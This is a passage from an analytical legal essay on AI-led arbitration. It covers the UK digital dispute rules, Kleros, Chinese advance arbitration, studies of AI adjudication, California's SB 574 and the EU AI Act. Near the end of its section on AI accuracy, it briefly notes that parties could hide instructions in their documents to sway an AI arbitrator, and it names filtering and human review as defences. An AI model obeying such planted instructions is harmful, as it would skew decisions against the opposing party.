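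Hochgürtel and Lehmann both conclude that crowd votes of this kind are not arbitral awards, because jurors predict a majority instead of looking for the right answer. The conclusion is persuasive, but it matters only when the winner needs a court to enforce the decision. That can happen because, as Lehmann points out, defendants may be unwilling or unable to lock up money in advance, and the locked sum may be too small. The builder's $20,000 in escrow would cover the unpaid price of the windows but not $50,000 of water damage, so whoever won that claim would have to collect it in the ordinary way.

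### Rules that make an AI agent's outcome binding

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, part of a government-backed initiative, has written rules that deal with this gap. Its *Digital Dispute Resolution Rules* (2021) are a template that parties can add to a contract or a smart contract with one sentence. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge responsible for civil justice in England and Wales, wrote the foreword.

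Rule 2 defines an "automatic dispute resolution process" as one that automatically selects "a person or panel or artificial intelligence agent" whose decision takes effect directly within the digital system. Under rule 4, the outcome is legally binding. Two firms could therefore have an AI agent decide whether a delivery of digital tokens met their contract, and have a program transfer the price at once.

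The Rules do not make that outcome an award. They define the tribunal as the arbitrators or experts appointed by the Society for Computers and Law, a British charity, which excludes an AI agent chosen by a program. Only the tribunal's decisions must be in writing and signed, and only those are "final and binding" under rule 16. The AI agent's outcome is binding but not expressly final. If the program failed to transfer the price, the winning firm would have to sue on the contract.

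Human arbitrators decide disputes that did not go through the automatic process, unless the parties chose an expert for that issue. A respondent has three days to answer, and the tribunal should normally decide within 30 days of its appointment. Under rule 11, the tribunal can use any digital key it has to change or cancel a digital asset, so human arbitrators can also carry out a decision without a court.

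It is less clear whether those arbitrators can correct the AI agent. Rule 5 excludes disputes that the automatic process has already dealt with. In guidance that is not part of the Rules, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests that arbitrators could decide whether the process "has worked as intended", and tells parties to agree on how the automatic process and arbitration should fit together. A firm would have a good case for arbitration if it complained that the agent had ignored half its evidence, but probably not if it merely thought the agent had judged the evidence badly. Careful parties would state in their contract which of these complaints arbitrators can hear before letting a program move money.

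The Rules also define broadly who is bound. An "interested party" includes someone who claims to control a digital asset because they know its key. A person who bought a token from its first owner might therefore be bound by an AI agent's decision, even if they had never read the original contract. Under the guidance, the parties must agree to the Rules in writing, so the buyer could argue that they are not bound, but the definition itself is broader. There appear to be no public figures on how often anyone has used the Rules.

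### A Kleros vote inside a Mexican award

In the Mexican rental case mentioned earlier, nothing was in escrow. The rent was in pesos, and no program could take it from the tenant's bank account. The landlord needed a court order, so the lease combined Kleros with a human arbitrator.

The parties signed the clause on September 1, 2020. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox*, the arbitrator received the claims and issued an order on November 3 referring the dispute to Kleros. The three jurors returned a decision in the landlord's favour on November 23, and the arbitrator issued an award four days later. The clause required the arbitrator to incorporate the Kleros decision "to govern the substance of the ruling", in asialaw's translation.

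Lehmann's complaint that the arbitrator pretended to have decided independently is only partly fair. The award describes the Kleros vote in its account of the procedure, but not in the part that contains the decision.

Virues's *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?* presents the enforcement order of May 28, 2021 as proof that existing law can accommodate such decisions. Virues, a Mexican lawyer who had been through Kleros's fellowship programme, reports that the court checked the clause and the proceedings and found nothing contrary to any statute. But the tenant apparently did not oppose enforcement. In a comment on the Kluwer article, Abeer Sharma points out that courts tend to enforce unopposed awards almost automatically, and that a request to annul this one would have been a real test.

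The Kluwer article offers two legal justifications for the method. The first is the parties' freedom to choose their procedure, which it says could even extend to a coin toss or a chess game with the arbitrator as referee. Lehmann's objection that a coin toss is not adjudication applies fully here. The second is that the arbitrator can treat the Kleros decision as having already settled the issue, as an earlier judgment would. But an arbitrator can do so only after accepting Kleros as a legitimate authority, which is the point in dispute.

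In January 2024, Mexico passed a law that has since permitted online procedures using automation and "decentralized justice protocols" if the parties expressly agree, according to *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Grayeb Cervantes and Payró Katthain, 2026). The parties are entitled to know how the system works. There are no public figures on the use of these procedures, and permitting a procedure does not by itself settle whether its output is an award. Still, a landlord using Kleros today would have less reason to leave Kleros out of the decision.

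### China's awards before any dispute

Chinese online lenders also needed the state's help, and sought it on a much larger scale. They had made huge numbers of small loans, and suing each borrower who defaulted would have cost too much. Some arbitration commissions offered them "advance arbitration". The borrower agreed to it when taking the loan, and before the borrower had missed a payment, the commission issued an award or a mediation statement, both of which Chinese courts can enforce. If the borrower later defaulted, the lender could take that document straight to the enforcement court.

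In June 2018 the Supreme People's Court stopped this in a formal reply to a question from the high court of Guangdong province. It reasoned that China's Arbitration Law allows arbitration of disputes that have already arisen, but these awards were made when the lender and borrower had no dispute. The court told judges to reject applications to enforce the awards and to dismiss any they had already accepted.

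The reply also covered commissions that had simply converted a settlement signed before the dispute into an award, or had denied borrowers basic rights such as presenting evidence, answering the claim and objecting to an arbitrator. Courts were to treat either practice as a breach of legal procedure, even if the loan contract included a waiver of those rights.

The ruling on waivers matters most for AI arbitration. Even if a lender had used software to produce a million such awards in a day, and every borrower had clicked to accept, the court's objection would have been the same, because no one had considered any borrower's side. The reply did not forbid online arbitration or large caseloads, and it told courts to enforce lawful awards promptly. A system that waited for a default, notified the borrower and considered the answer would avoid these particular objections. The Ninth Circuit was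 similarly concerned with what individual customers could do to defend themselves when it refused to enforce Ticketmaster's mass procedure in *Heckman*.

Chinese courts could stop the lenders because the borrowers had already spent the money, and only the state could make them repay it. If each borrower had locked up collateral in a smart contract, the lender could have taken it after the same empty procedure without going to court, and the borrower would have had to bring the case. A court's power to refuse enforcement therefore protects people only against decisions that need a court to enforce them. European rules on platforms' own decisions address some of those that take effect without a court.

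### Disputes between software agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as finding a supplier and buying a dataset. If the data is useless, the buyer's agent may demand a refund and the seller's agent may refuse. The sums can be tiny and the agents' owners may be in different countries, so a human arbitrator would usually cost more than the claim is worth.

Systems for payments by software agents are further along than systems for resolving their disputes. In April, Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) reported that the three companies were forming a foundation to run x402, a protocol that lets software pay instantly without a human. Instant payment makes disputes harder to resolve, because the seller already has the money by the time the buyer's agent examines the data. Escrow would solve that, but a person or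 a machine would then have to decide when to release the funds.

The most ambitious proposal is the Internet Court, which 27 companies launched on July 10, 2026. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes it as an open standard that lets two AI agents make a deal, put the payment in escrow and resolve a dispute in one system. The GenLayer Foundation leads it. On GenLayer's own blockchain, computers use language models to vote on questions that ordinary code can't answer. The launch shows that companies want such a system, but there is no public count of the real disputes it has decided.

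Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, has described a similar project for its Arc blockchain. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) reports that AI jurors or arbitrators would work alongside human arbitrators, reviewing AI agents' work and deciding whether to release payment. In October, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described this as a plan, not a service already running.

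Kleros has tested AI jurors. In 2025 it opened an Automated Curation Court, with rules and fees designed for them, and ran a series of test cases. Its staff then gave language models 99 of Lemon's real customer disputes and the same instructions as the human jurors. The results, reported in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, show how much a platform could change outcomes by replacing one model with another. Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer in 14 cases. Its successor, Opus 4.8, decided 11 of the 99 cases differently, ten of them in Lemon's favour, which left customers with five wins.

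One of the 99 customers had challenged a payment of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022. Both models rated Lemon's defence as weak, but the older one rated the customer's case of fraud as strong, while the newer one ruled that the customer had not proved the claim. The experiment did not affect anyone's money. If Lemon used such a model to make its real decisions, though, a software update could cost the next customer $60 with no change in the contract or the evidence. Lemon would already hold the account, so the customer would have to sue to get the money back.

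## How well AI systems decide disputes, and whether people accept it

Kleros's test on Lemon's customer disputes showed that two models can decide some of the same cases differently. It could not show which model decided better, because that depends on how many customers deserved to win. Most research on AI adjudication has the same problem, yet defenders of AI arbitration often assume that software already decides as well as people do. Gandall and colleagues claim that Arbitrus "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now". *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of presentation slides from the AAA and its international division, the ICDR, makes the milder claim that better accuracy is among the benefits of AI in arbitration.

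### What deciding well could mean

Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, a magazine article for lawyers, divides judicial fairness into several parts. One is accuracy, or finding the right legal rules and the facts that trigger them. Another is fidelity, or applying the law even if the judge dislikes the result. In the window dispute, an accurate arbitrator would read the clause on late completion correctly and work out who caused the delay, and a faithful one would apply the clause even if it seemed harsh.

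Consistency and equal treatment are easier to test. A researcher can submit the same file twice, or swap the order of the two sides' papers, and see whether the result changes. But neither quality shows that the decisions are correct, since software that always ruled for the subcontractor would be consistent and a coin toss would treat both sides equally.

Many studies measure how often software agrees with human decisions, because those decisions are readily available as an answer key. Arbitration awards are particularly poor for this purpose. Appeals correct some of judges' mistakes, but courts don't review the merits of awards, so a wrong award looks the same in the records as a right one. In *Oxford Health*, Justice Alito thought the arbitrator had probably misread the contract, but the ruling stood. Researchers who used that ruling as the correct answer would mark a model wrong for reading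 the contract as Alito did.

Agreement can also be high because one side wins most cases. If trademark owners won nine in ten domain-name disputes, a program that always sided with them would agree with the panels 90% of the time without reading any of the cases.

### Arbitrus's test on invented disputes

Fortuna tested Arbitrus on 100 short, invented disputes. For each one, a language model wrote a brief for each side and Arbitrus wrote an opinion. Human graders then checked the opinions for invented facts or cases, unanswered questions, and irrelevant citations. They found irrelevant citations in two opinions and neither of the other faults in any.

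None of these checks measures whether the right side won. Gandall and colleagues note that identifying the best answer, rather than just an acceptable one, would take considerably more research. They write in another footnote that the study did not aim to show that the whole system was "empirically justified". No human arbitrators decided the same disputes, so the test can't support the claim that Arbitrus performs as well as they do.

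The grading also seems lenient. In one published opinion, a Louisiana builder claimed $180,000 from a developer, who said the work was late and substandard, much as the builder does in the window dispute. Arbitrus relied on a precedent in which, according to its own summary, an appeal court sent a case back because the parties genuinely disagreed about defects. It found a similar disagreement here and concluded that it had to rule for the builder, but the precedent only supports examining the evidence.

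In another opinion, an Oregon manufacturer claimed $1.2 million after a fire, and its insurer blamed poor maintenance. Arbitrus ruled for the insurer, relying on a case about a guarantee fund for insolvent insurers that had nothing to do with maintenance. The graders counted the law in both opinions as relevant.

Respondents won 66 of the 100 disputes. Gandall and colleagues concede that this could indicate structural bias, but they think it more likely that respondents relied on law while claimants mostly appealed to general fairness. That is a poor explanation for the 62 contract disputes, of which respondents won 40, because claimants in those disputes normally rely on the contract. Still, 66 isn't necessarily too many, because claimants have to prove their claims and a fair arbitrator could easily reject more than half of them.

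The test also left out much of what arbitrators do. Arbitrus received two complete briefs, with no witnesses and no new evidence halfway through. The researchers left long cases and deceptively presented facts to future studies. A newer model would probably choose better precedents than Arbitrus did in early 2025, but the same test would still not show whether it picked the right winner.

### Agreement with earlier human decisions

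*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives language models summaries of real domain-name and Indian car insurance disputes. The models identify the stronger side, decide whether to accept each demand, and rate each argument as strong or weak. The researchers tested three models, none of them trained on past disputes of these kinds, and compared the answers with the human tribunals' decisions.

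Checking each demand is better than counting winners. In the window dispute, an arbitrator might order the builder to pay for the windows but deduct something for the leaking frames. A test that recorded only that the subcontractor won would miss the deduction.

One of the insurance cases shows the limits of treating the last decision as the correct answer. A truck owner took out a policy on December 19, 2002, and said thieves took the truck four days later. The insurer said they took it the day before the policy began. A district commission told the owner to try the civil courts. A state commission ordered the insurer to pay, and the national commission upheld that order, relying on a police report that a court had accepted. The last decision is a sensible benchmark because it came after two earlier rounds, but it doesn't prove when the thieves took the truck, and a model that agreed with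 the district commission would still be marked wrong.

The summaries might also make the models' task too easy. They come from tribunals' decisions, and a tribunal that has already chosen a winner may describe the facts in that side's favour. Pawar and colleagues designed DRAssist to help a human decide, rather than to replace the tribunal, and they warn against treating the "stronger party" it identifies as the winner.

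*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a Justice Quarterly article on criminal sentencing, compared models' sentences with the average sentence that judges chose. It acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did, and the article suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately.

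This follows only if the average is about right. Suppose the right sentence is two years and the judges' average is four. A judge who chooses three years is then closer to the right answer than a model that chooses four. The study is better evidence that models vary less than judges do. Consistency is valuable because two people with the same case should get the same result, but it doesn't show that the models are accurate.

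### Language models and federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 U.S. federal judges. Each judge had decided a fictional appeal in an international war crimes case, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy influenced the judges. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, instead followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

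GPT-4o did better than the judges by the standard of fidelity, but Posner doubts that this makes it a better judge. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His worry is more persuasive for criminal appeals than for commercial contracts, since two firms that negotiated a clause on late completion may want an arbitrator who applies it strictly. But contracts also contain words like "reasonable", which take judgment about people and their trade to apply.

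Posner also described a follow-up experiment in which judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. The law school's account omits the sample sizes and the models' names, but the experiment is still the best evidence for defenders of AI arbitration, because the question had an answer under the rules and the judges and models faced the same problem.

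The result applies best to disputes in which the parties agree on the facts and a clear rule covers them. But the window dispute is mostly about what happened on a building site, so an arbitrator has to decide whether the site diary is reliable before applying any rule about delay.

Posner also doubts whether a model's legal argument, even a plausible one, explains why the model reached its conclusion. Human judges sometimes have the same problem, and Posner describes a gap between how they justify decisions in public and how they make them. With a model, the gap can occasionally be visible in the written answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), models wrote out their reasoning and then named the winner on the last line. Sometimes the named winner appeared to contradict the reasoning.

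### How wording and advocacy change the result

Small changes in a question can also change a model's answer. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret legal texts that courts are supposed to read as an ordinary speaker would. Changing the format of the question could produce a very different conclusion, and the models' answers matched human judgments only weakly to moderately. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen dispute the idea that asking a language model what a text means makes judges more objective.

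These findings may differ from the perfect consistency in Posner's follow-up because the tasks were different. Rules on which law applies, as in the follow-up, are meant to produce one answer. A model could be reliable on those and still be unstable on questions open to reasonable disagreement, such as whether an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. One federal appeals judge consulted an AI model on that question.

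In AI arbitration, the provider chooses how to phrase the questions the AI answers, so it could unintentionally affect the outcome of close cases. The provider could check for this by asking each important question in several forms and sending the case to a human whenever the answers differ.

The wording of the parties' arguments matters too. Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had four language models write arguments for both sides, then gave pairs of opposing arguments to 20 model set-ups acting as judge. The two arguments in each pair came from different models, with sides assigned at random. If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each advocate would have won about half the time.

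The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. With late-2025 versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT as judges, GPT-5.1 generally won about 66% to 79% of these contests. Giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case made little difference, so the weaker advocates were probably not losing just because they had missed the best points.

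Some of this is desirable, because an arbitrator who can't be persuaded isn't considering the parties' arguments. A low score isn't always a good sign either, since a model could get one by ignoring both arguments and picking whichever party came first. The 63% figure came from GPT-5-nano, a small model set to do almost no reasoning, which may have been bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

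The main experiment had no human judges, so it can't show whether people resist a skilled advocate better than AI judges do. The models used as judges are also at least a year old. No published study appears to compare the models of late 2026 with human arbitrators on the same real disputes, or to test the AAA's AI Arbitrator in that way.

### One model in thousands of cases

Suppose 1,000 customers have disputes over the same unclear clause in a phone contract, and any decision-maker has a 10% chance of misreading it. If 50 human arbitrators take 20 cases each, about five will misread the clause and about 100 customers will get the wrong result. If one model decides every case and always reads the clause the same way, it has a 90% chance of getting all 1,000 cases right and a 10% chance of getting them all wrong.

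Even if one AI model makes as many mistakes on average as a group of human arbitrators, its mistakes are harder to notice. Human arbitrators interpreting the same clause would produce conflicting awards, which might prompt someone to look at the clause again, whereas a thousand identical awards from a model seem reliable. However, once someone finds the model's mistake, one update can prevent it in every later case.

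Finding patterns in awards usually means comparing them, which is difficult because arbitration is private. In the 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, 90% of respondents did not favour public hearings in commercial arbitration. A provider could keep awards confidential while letting an independent auditor examine them for patterns.

A model can also have a consistent leaning that isn't strictly a mistake. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether breaking a contract is a wrong or a party is free to walk away if it pays damages. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* argues that choosing a language model now involves taking a position in this debate. Rizner works for Filevine, a legal technology company, but the argument doesn't depend on which company's product is better. If a provider uses one model for every contract claim, the model's leaning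 works much like a rule of law.

A company that arbitrates often can learn such leanings by testing its arguments on the same model, and Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that this could help it a lot in close cases. The customer probably won't do the same testing, since they have only one case and may have written the claim in an evening.

Customers can close part of this gap by having a good language model write their claim. In the experiment, advocates based on Claude and Gemini were about equally persuasive, so neither side gained much when they faced each other. But even with a well-written claim, the customer doesn't know what worked in the company's last 5,000 cases. A provider could make disputes fairer by publishing anonymised awards, or by giving both sides the same chance to test their arguments.

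Parties may also write documents to influence the software in ways that no human reader would notice, most obviously by including hidden instructions. Fortuna's test didn't cover deliberate deception. Providers can filter out text that is invisible to people, and they can have someone read the original documents when a result looks odd. It is harder to set limits on phrasing that happens to sway a model, since lawyers have always adapted their arguments to the arbitrator.

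### What the public and practitioners think

An accurate system could still fail if people saw it as unfair. In two experiments published in 2022 as *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public about hypothetical proceedings before human and AI judges. People generally saw the human proceedings as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. In some circumstances, people thought the AI court was no less fair than the human one.

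People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they believed humans were more accurate and more thorough. If so, good evidence of an AI's accuracy could change their minds. However, the AAA's service lacks a hearing, one of the features that made AI judges more acceptable. People who rated imaginary cases might also react differently if an AI's decision lost them $20,000.

People often like machine-written text when they don't know a machine wrote it. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko and Salinas had 16 American law professors compare anonymous answers to 40 questions from contracts courses. Across 2,918 comparisons, the professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of the professors' answers.

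Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, found something similar in mediation. Evaluators compared messages written by GPT-4o and by humans for 50 invented disputes, and rated the model's as equal or better in 84% of the disputes. The humans also misunderstood the disputes more often. But the humans who wrote the messages were the researchers, and none had experience as a mediator.

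Neither study asked a model to weigh conflicting evidence and choose a winner. They suggest that people resist AI decisions partly because the decisions are labelled as AI. They also suggest that in AI-led arbitration, a human arbitrator may find it harder to spot a mistake in a draft that reads better than their own work.

Arbitration practitioners are more willing to use AI in their work than to have it decide their cases. The White & Case survey, which received 2,402 questionnaire responses, predicts that AI use will grow significantly over the next five years. In August 2025, Asia Business Daily's *91% of Arbitration Practitioners Plan to Use AI* quoted a specialist lawyer who praised AI translation but said most practitioners opposed using AI for awards because it was hard to trust.

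Arbitrators have been slow to adopt generative AI. In a survey by the National Academy of Arbitrators (2025), 13% had used it in their work as neutrals. The Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* contrasts this with the American Bar Association's finding that 31% of lawyers used such tools in 2025. About a quarter of the arbitrators were at least conditionally open to AI, and some already used it to summarise briefs. These answers concern AI as an aid to arbitrators, so they are weak evidence of whether arbitrators would accept software as a replacement.

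Trust is also limited among people who might choose an AI arbitrator for their company. Only 37% of 500 legal and business leaders trusted generative AI in high-stakes decisions, according to the ABA Journal's *How much do legal leaders trust artificial intelligence in high-stakes decisions?*. The survey came from Paragon Legal, which has an interest in the subject because it supplies legal services to companies.

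The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reported a more encouraging result in September. In a study with the legal research company Jus Mundi, arbitration professionals who regularly used AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who did not. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so this difference doesn't establish that using AI increases trust, as the title implies. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they started using AI.

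The AAA and Jus Mundi both gain if arbitration professionals trust AI, because the AAA sells AI-led arbitration and Jus Mundi (2025) promotes its own arbitration tool, Jus AI. The finding may still be true, but the views of professionals who use AI for research are a poor guide to how a losing customer would feel about an AI-written award.

Parties' choices when their own money is at stake are better evidence of acceptance than any survey. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, reported in March that lawyers were excited about the AI arbitrator but that many were reluctant to go first. Their caution is reasonable, because a lawyer who recommends an untested arbitrator and loses will have to justify the recommendation to the client. The AAA could make the decision easier by publishing how often its software and experienced arbitrators disagree on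 the same closed cases.

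## Public rules that the parties' consent cannot waive

A public rule might prevent two companies from using an AI arbitrator even if they have tested it, found it accurate and chosen it with full knowledge of how it works. Much of contract law applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, but a mandatory rule applies whatever they have agreed. For example, an employee who signs a contract for less than the minimum wage can still claim the minimum wage.

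Some countries require arbitrators to be natural persons, and the parties cannot waive that requirement, but most such laws predate AI arbitration. Newer rules deal with AI directly. California forbids arbitrators to hand any part of a decision to generative AI. The European Union regulates the software and in some cases gives people a right to have a human review the result.

### California's ban on delegation

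California's governor approved SB 574 on September 30, 2026, after both houses passed the final text with no votes against it. The act adds section 1282.1 to the state's Code of Civil Procedure. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator may not "delegate any part of their decisionmaking process to any generative artificial intelligence tool". An arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment.

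The section doesn't specify a start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026. Because it regulates what arbitrators do, it would presumably apply from then on even under contracts signed years earlier.

These rules still allow AI-assisted arbitration. An arbitrator can use software to transcribe a hearing or look for precedents, and the disclosure rule is based on the assumption that arbitrators will sometimes rely on information from AI.

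The ban on delegation poses a much greater problem for AI-led arbitration. Under the AAA's rules, the software reaches a "preliminary decision" that a human arbitrator then reviews, and in ordinary English a preliminary decision is part of a decision-making process. In *AI in ADR*, Puri concluded from an earlier draft of the act that California cases could not use the AAA's AI Arbitrator, and the final act keeps the ban. In July, before the governor signed the act, the AAA's platform already did not offer binding arbitration in California.

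The AAA could point out that legislators removed clauses from earlier drafts that told arbitrators not to let AI replace their independent analysis, and to avoid giving it any task that could influence a decision. Removing those clauses might suggest that software may analyse a case and draft an award if a human reviews the work. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) had described the arbitrator clauses as mostly using synonyms for "delegate", so removing some of them may have changed very little.

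The legislative analyses in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) name the AAA's service and describe the bill as an attempt to keep arbitration providers from using AI "to make the actual judgment in the case". The AAA can fairly reply that its human arbitrator makes the actual judgment. That reply would be convincing if the arbitrator worked through each issue and told the software what to conclude, but much weaker if the arbitrator started from the software's conclusion and found nothing to change.

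Section 1282.1 contains no exception for parties who consent. The parties might still try to waive it under California's Civil Code, which lets people waive a law that exists solely for their benefit, but not one established for a public reason. They could cite the bill's author, Senator Thomas Umberg, who wrote that the bill "protects those receiving legal services". But the Assembly's judiciary committee also described the bill's purpose as protecting the integrity of the legal system, which is a public reason.

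A court would probably treat the ban as mandatory. Legislators knew that the AAA's service required both sides to opt in, so an exception for consent would have exempted the service they were discussing.

### Software that the parties named from the start

Suppose a hotel in Los Angeles buys $200,000 of furniture from a factory in Oregon. The contract names an AI system as the sole arbitrator and Los Angeles as the seat. The hotel complains that the furniture arrived scratched, and the system orders the hotel to pay the full price.

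Read literally, section 1282.1 does not apply here, because it forbids an arbitrator to delegate and the software is itself the arbitrator. The ban would then cover a service in which a human reviews every draft but not one in which no human reads the file. One of the analyses on CalMatters refers to "human and computer" arbitrators when it explains the act's complaints procedure, so some legislative staff apparently thought that software could be an arbitrator.

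The hotel could ask the court to read the section in light of its purpose, which was to keep AI from making the decision. A better argument, which does not require stretching the word "delegate", is that software can't be an arbitrator under California's arbitration act. The act refers to a "person" serving as a neutral arbitrator and making disclosures, and it requires arbitrators to sign the award. If the court agrees, the factory has no award for it to confirm.

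Naming a company as arbitrator and letting its software decide might work under the FAA, but it would violate section 1282.1 in California. That section forbids arbitrators from delegating the decision to software, and naming the company would make it an arbitrator.

The ban also applies only to generative AI, which the act defines as a system that can generate content, such as text or images, resembling its training data. That definition excludes blind-bidding tools and simple programs that classify workers as employees or contractors. But it depends on what a system can do rather than how someone uses it, so an arbitrator who asks a language model for a one-word answer about who should win is still using generative AI.

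### What happens to an award that breaks the ban

Section 1282.1 sets no penalty for arbitrators and does not void their awards. The losing party would have to rely on California's existing grounds for annulment.

The most promising ground is in section 1286.2, which requires a court to annul an award if the arbitrators' conduct broke a provision of the state's arbitration act and substantially prejudiced a party's rights. Section 1282.1 is part of that act, so a breach of it should count, but the hotel would still have to show prejudice. That would be fairly easy if a human arbitrator had signed a draft that overlooked the photographs of the scratches. If the draft was careful and correct, the hotel would have to argue that losing the arbitrator's own judgment was prejudice enough.

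The hotel could also argue that the arbitrator had exceeded their powers. California courts rarely review the merits of an award, but they have annulled some on this ground because the awards violated a right that a party could not waive or a clear public policy set by the legislature. It is an open question whether the ban on delegation expresses such a policy.

SB 574 also lets the State Bar, or an organisation it approves, investigate complaints about arbitrators and arbitration providers in its certification programme. The State Bar can revoke a member's certification, but joining is voluntary, so a company can avoid that penalty by not joining. The programme was not yet operating in August 2026.

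### Whether the Federal Arbitration Act displaces the ban

The FAA overrides conflicting state law, and no court has yet decided whether section 1282.1 conflicts with it. If the hotel relied on the section, the factory would answer that federal law protects both companies' choice of an AI arbitrator.

The factory would first cite *Southland v. Keating* (1984). Owners of 7-Eleven franchises in California wanted a court to hear their claims under the state's franchise law, despite their arbitration clauses. California's supreme court had interpreted that law as giving them a right to a court hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the FAA applies in state courts too, and that a state cannot make an arbitration agreement unenforceable by guaranteeing a court hearing.

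The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Kindred Nursing v. Clark* (2017), where relatives had used powers of attorney to sign arbitration agreements for nursing-home residents in Kentucky. The state's highest court refused to enforce the agreements because the powers of attorney did not specifically mention giving up the right to a jury. The Supreme Court held, seven to one, that this rule singled out arbitration for worse treatment, although it was worded as a rule about jury trials.

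Section 1282.1 is easier to attack than Kentucky's rule in one respect, because it is openly about arbitrators. It also restricts the parties' choice of who decides and how, which is one of the main reasons people arbitrate. The factory could add that California regulates its judges' use of AI less strictly. Legislators dropped a proposal that judges disclose their use of AI, and SB 574 only requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit its standard on the subject. The Los Angeles County Superior Court has been testing an AI clerk for judges, according to CalMatters. The comparison is imperfect because an AI clerk helps a judge and does not issue rulings.

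The state would answer that *Southland* and *Kindred* concerned rules that kept disputes out of arbitration. Under section 1282.1, the hotel and the factory would still have to arbitrate, but before someone who makes the decision personally. The same act forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to AI, so legislators did not single out arbitration.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) reached the same conclusion in January, reasoning that the bill was a guideline on using AI and did not affect the arbitration of claims. This reasoning is weak because the bill imposes a ban, not a guideline, and the committee cited no court decision on the point. *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* also shows that the FAA can override a state rule that leaves people in arbitration but changes how it works. The Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use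 in arbitration* (2026) presented the bill as a test of how far the state could go.

California's best precedent is *Volt v. Stanford* (1989). Stanford University's contract with a building contractor adopted the law of the project's location. A California rule allowed courts to pause an arbitration while a related lawsuit went ahead, and the FAA had no such rule. The Supreme Court voted six to two to let California apply its rule. It accepted the state court's finding that the parties had chosen California's arbitration rules, and held that the FAA does not favour any particular set of procedures.

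But *Volt* was about respecting the parties' agreement, and the hotel and the factory agreed to an AI arbitrator. A general clause choosing California law would probably not override that agreement. In *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a contract's general choice of New York law did not bring in a New York rule limiting what arbitrators could award.

The likely result therefore depends on what the contract provides:

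- If the contract names a human arbitrator and doesn't mention AI, the ban should stand. It protects the choice that the parties made.
- If the contract calls for AI-led arbitration, the factory has a strong case. A human arbitrator signs the award, so the process probably counts as arbitration under the FAA, and the state is forbidding a procedure that both sides chose.
- If the contract names only software, the factory must first persuade the court that the process is arbitration under the FAA at all. If it isn't, the FAA can't displace anything.

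Another new California law could prevent the factory from falling back on state law in the last case. According to *California Embraces the Federal Arbitration Act* (Chilco, Devane and Friedman, 2026), from January 1, 2027 nobody can use California law to compel arbitration with parties the FAA doesn't cover, or of claims that federal law excludes from mandatory arbitration. A court could limit the new law to those exclusions, or extend it to a clause that fails because it names software.

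Companies that want to avoid this argument could choose Nevada as the seat, because section 1282.1 is part of California's arbitration law and nothing in its text extends it to arbitrations elsewhere.

### The EU's rules for the software

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and does not forbid arbitrators to delegate to them. Its strictest duties apply to systems it permits but classes as high-risk.

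Under point 8(a) of Annex III, that class includes AI meant to help courts with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying that law to a particular case. It also includes AI intended "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, limits the alternative dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

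In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), the draft would cover arbitration because awards bind the parties, but it usually wouldn't cover mediation. The draft reads the "and" between researching the law and applying it in the AI Act as "or", so a system that does only one of them would be covered, even if it doesn't decide anything or recommend a result.

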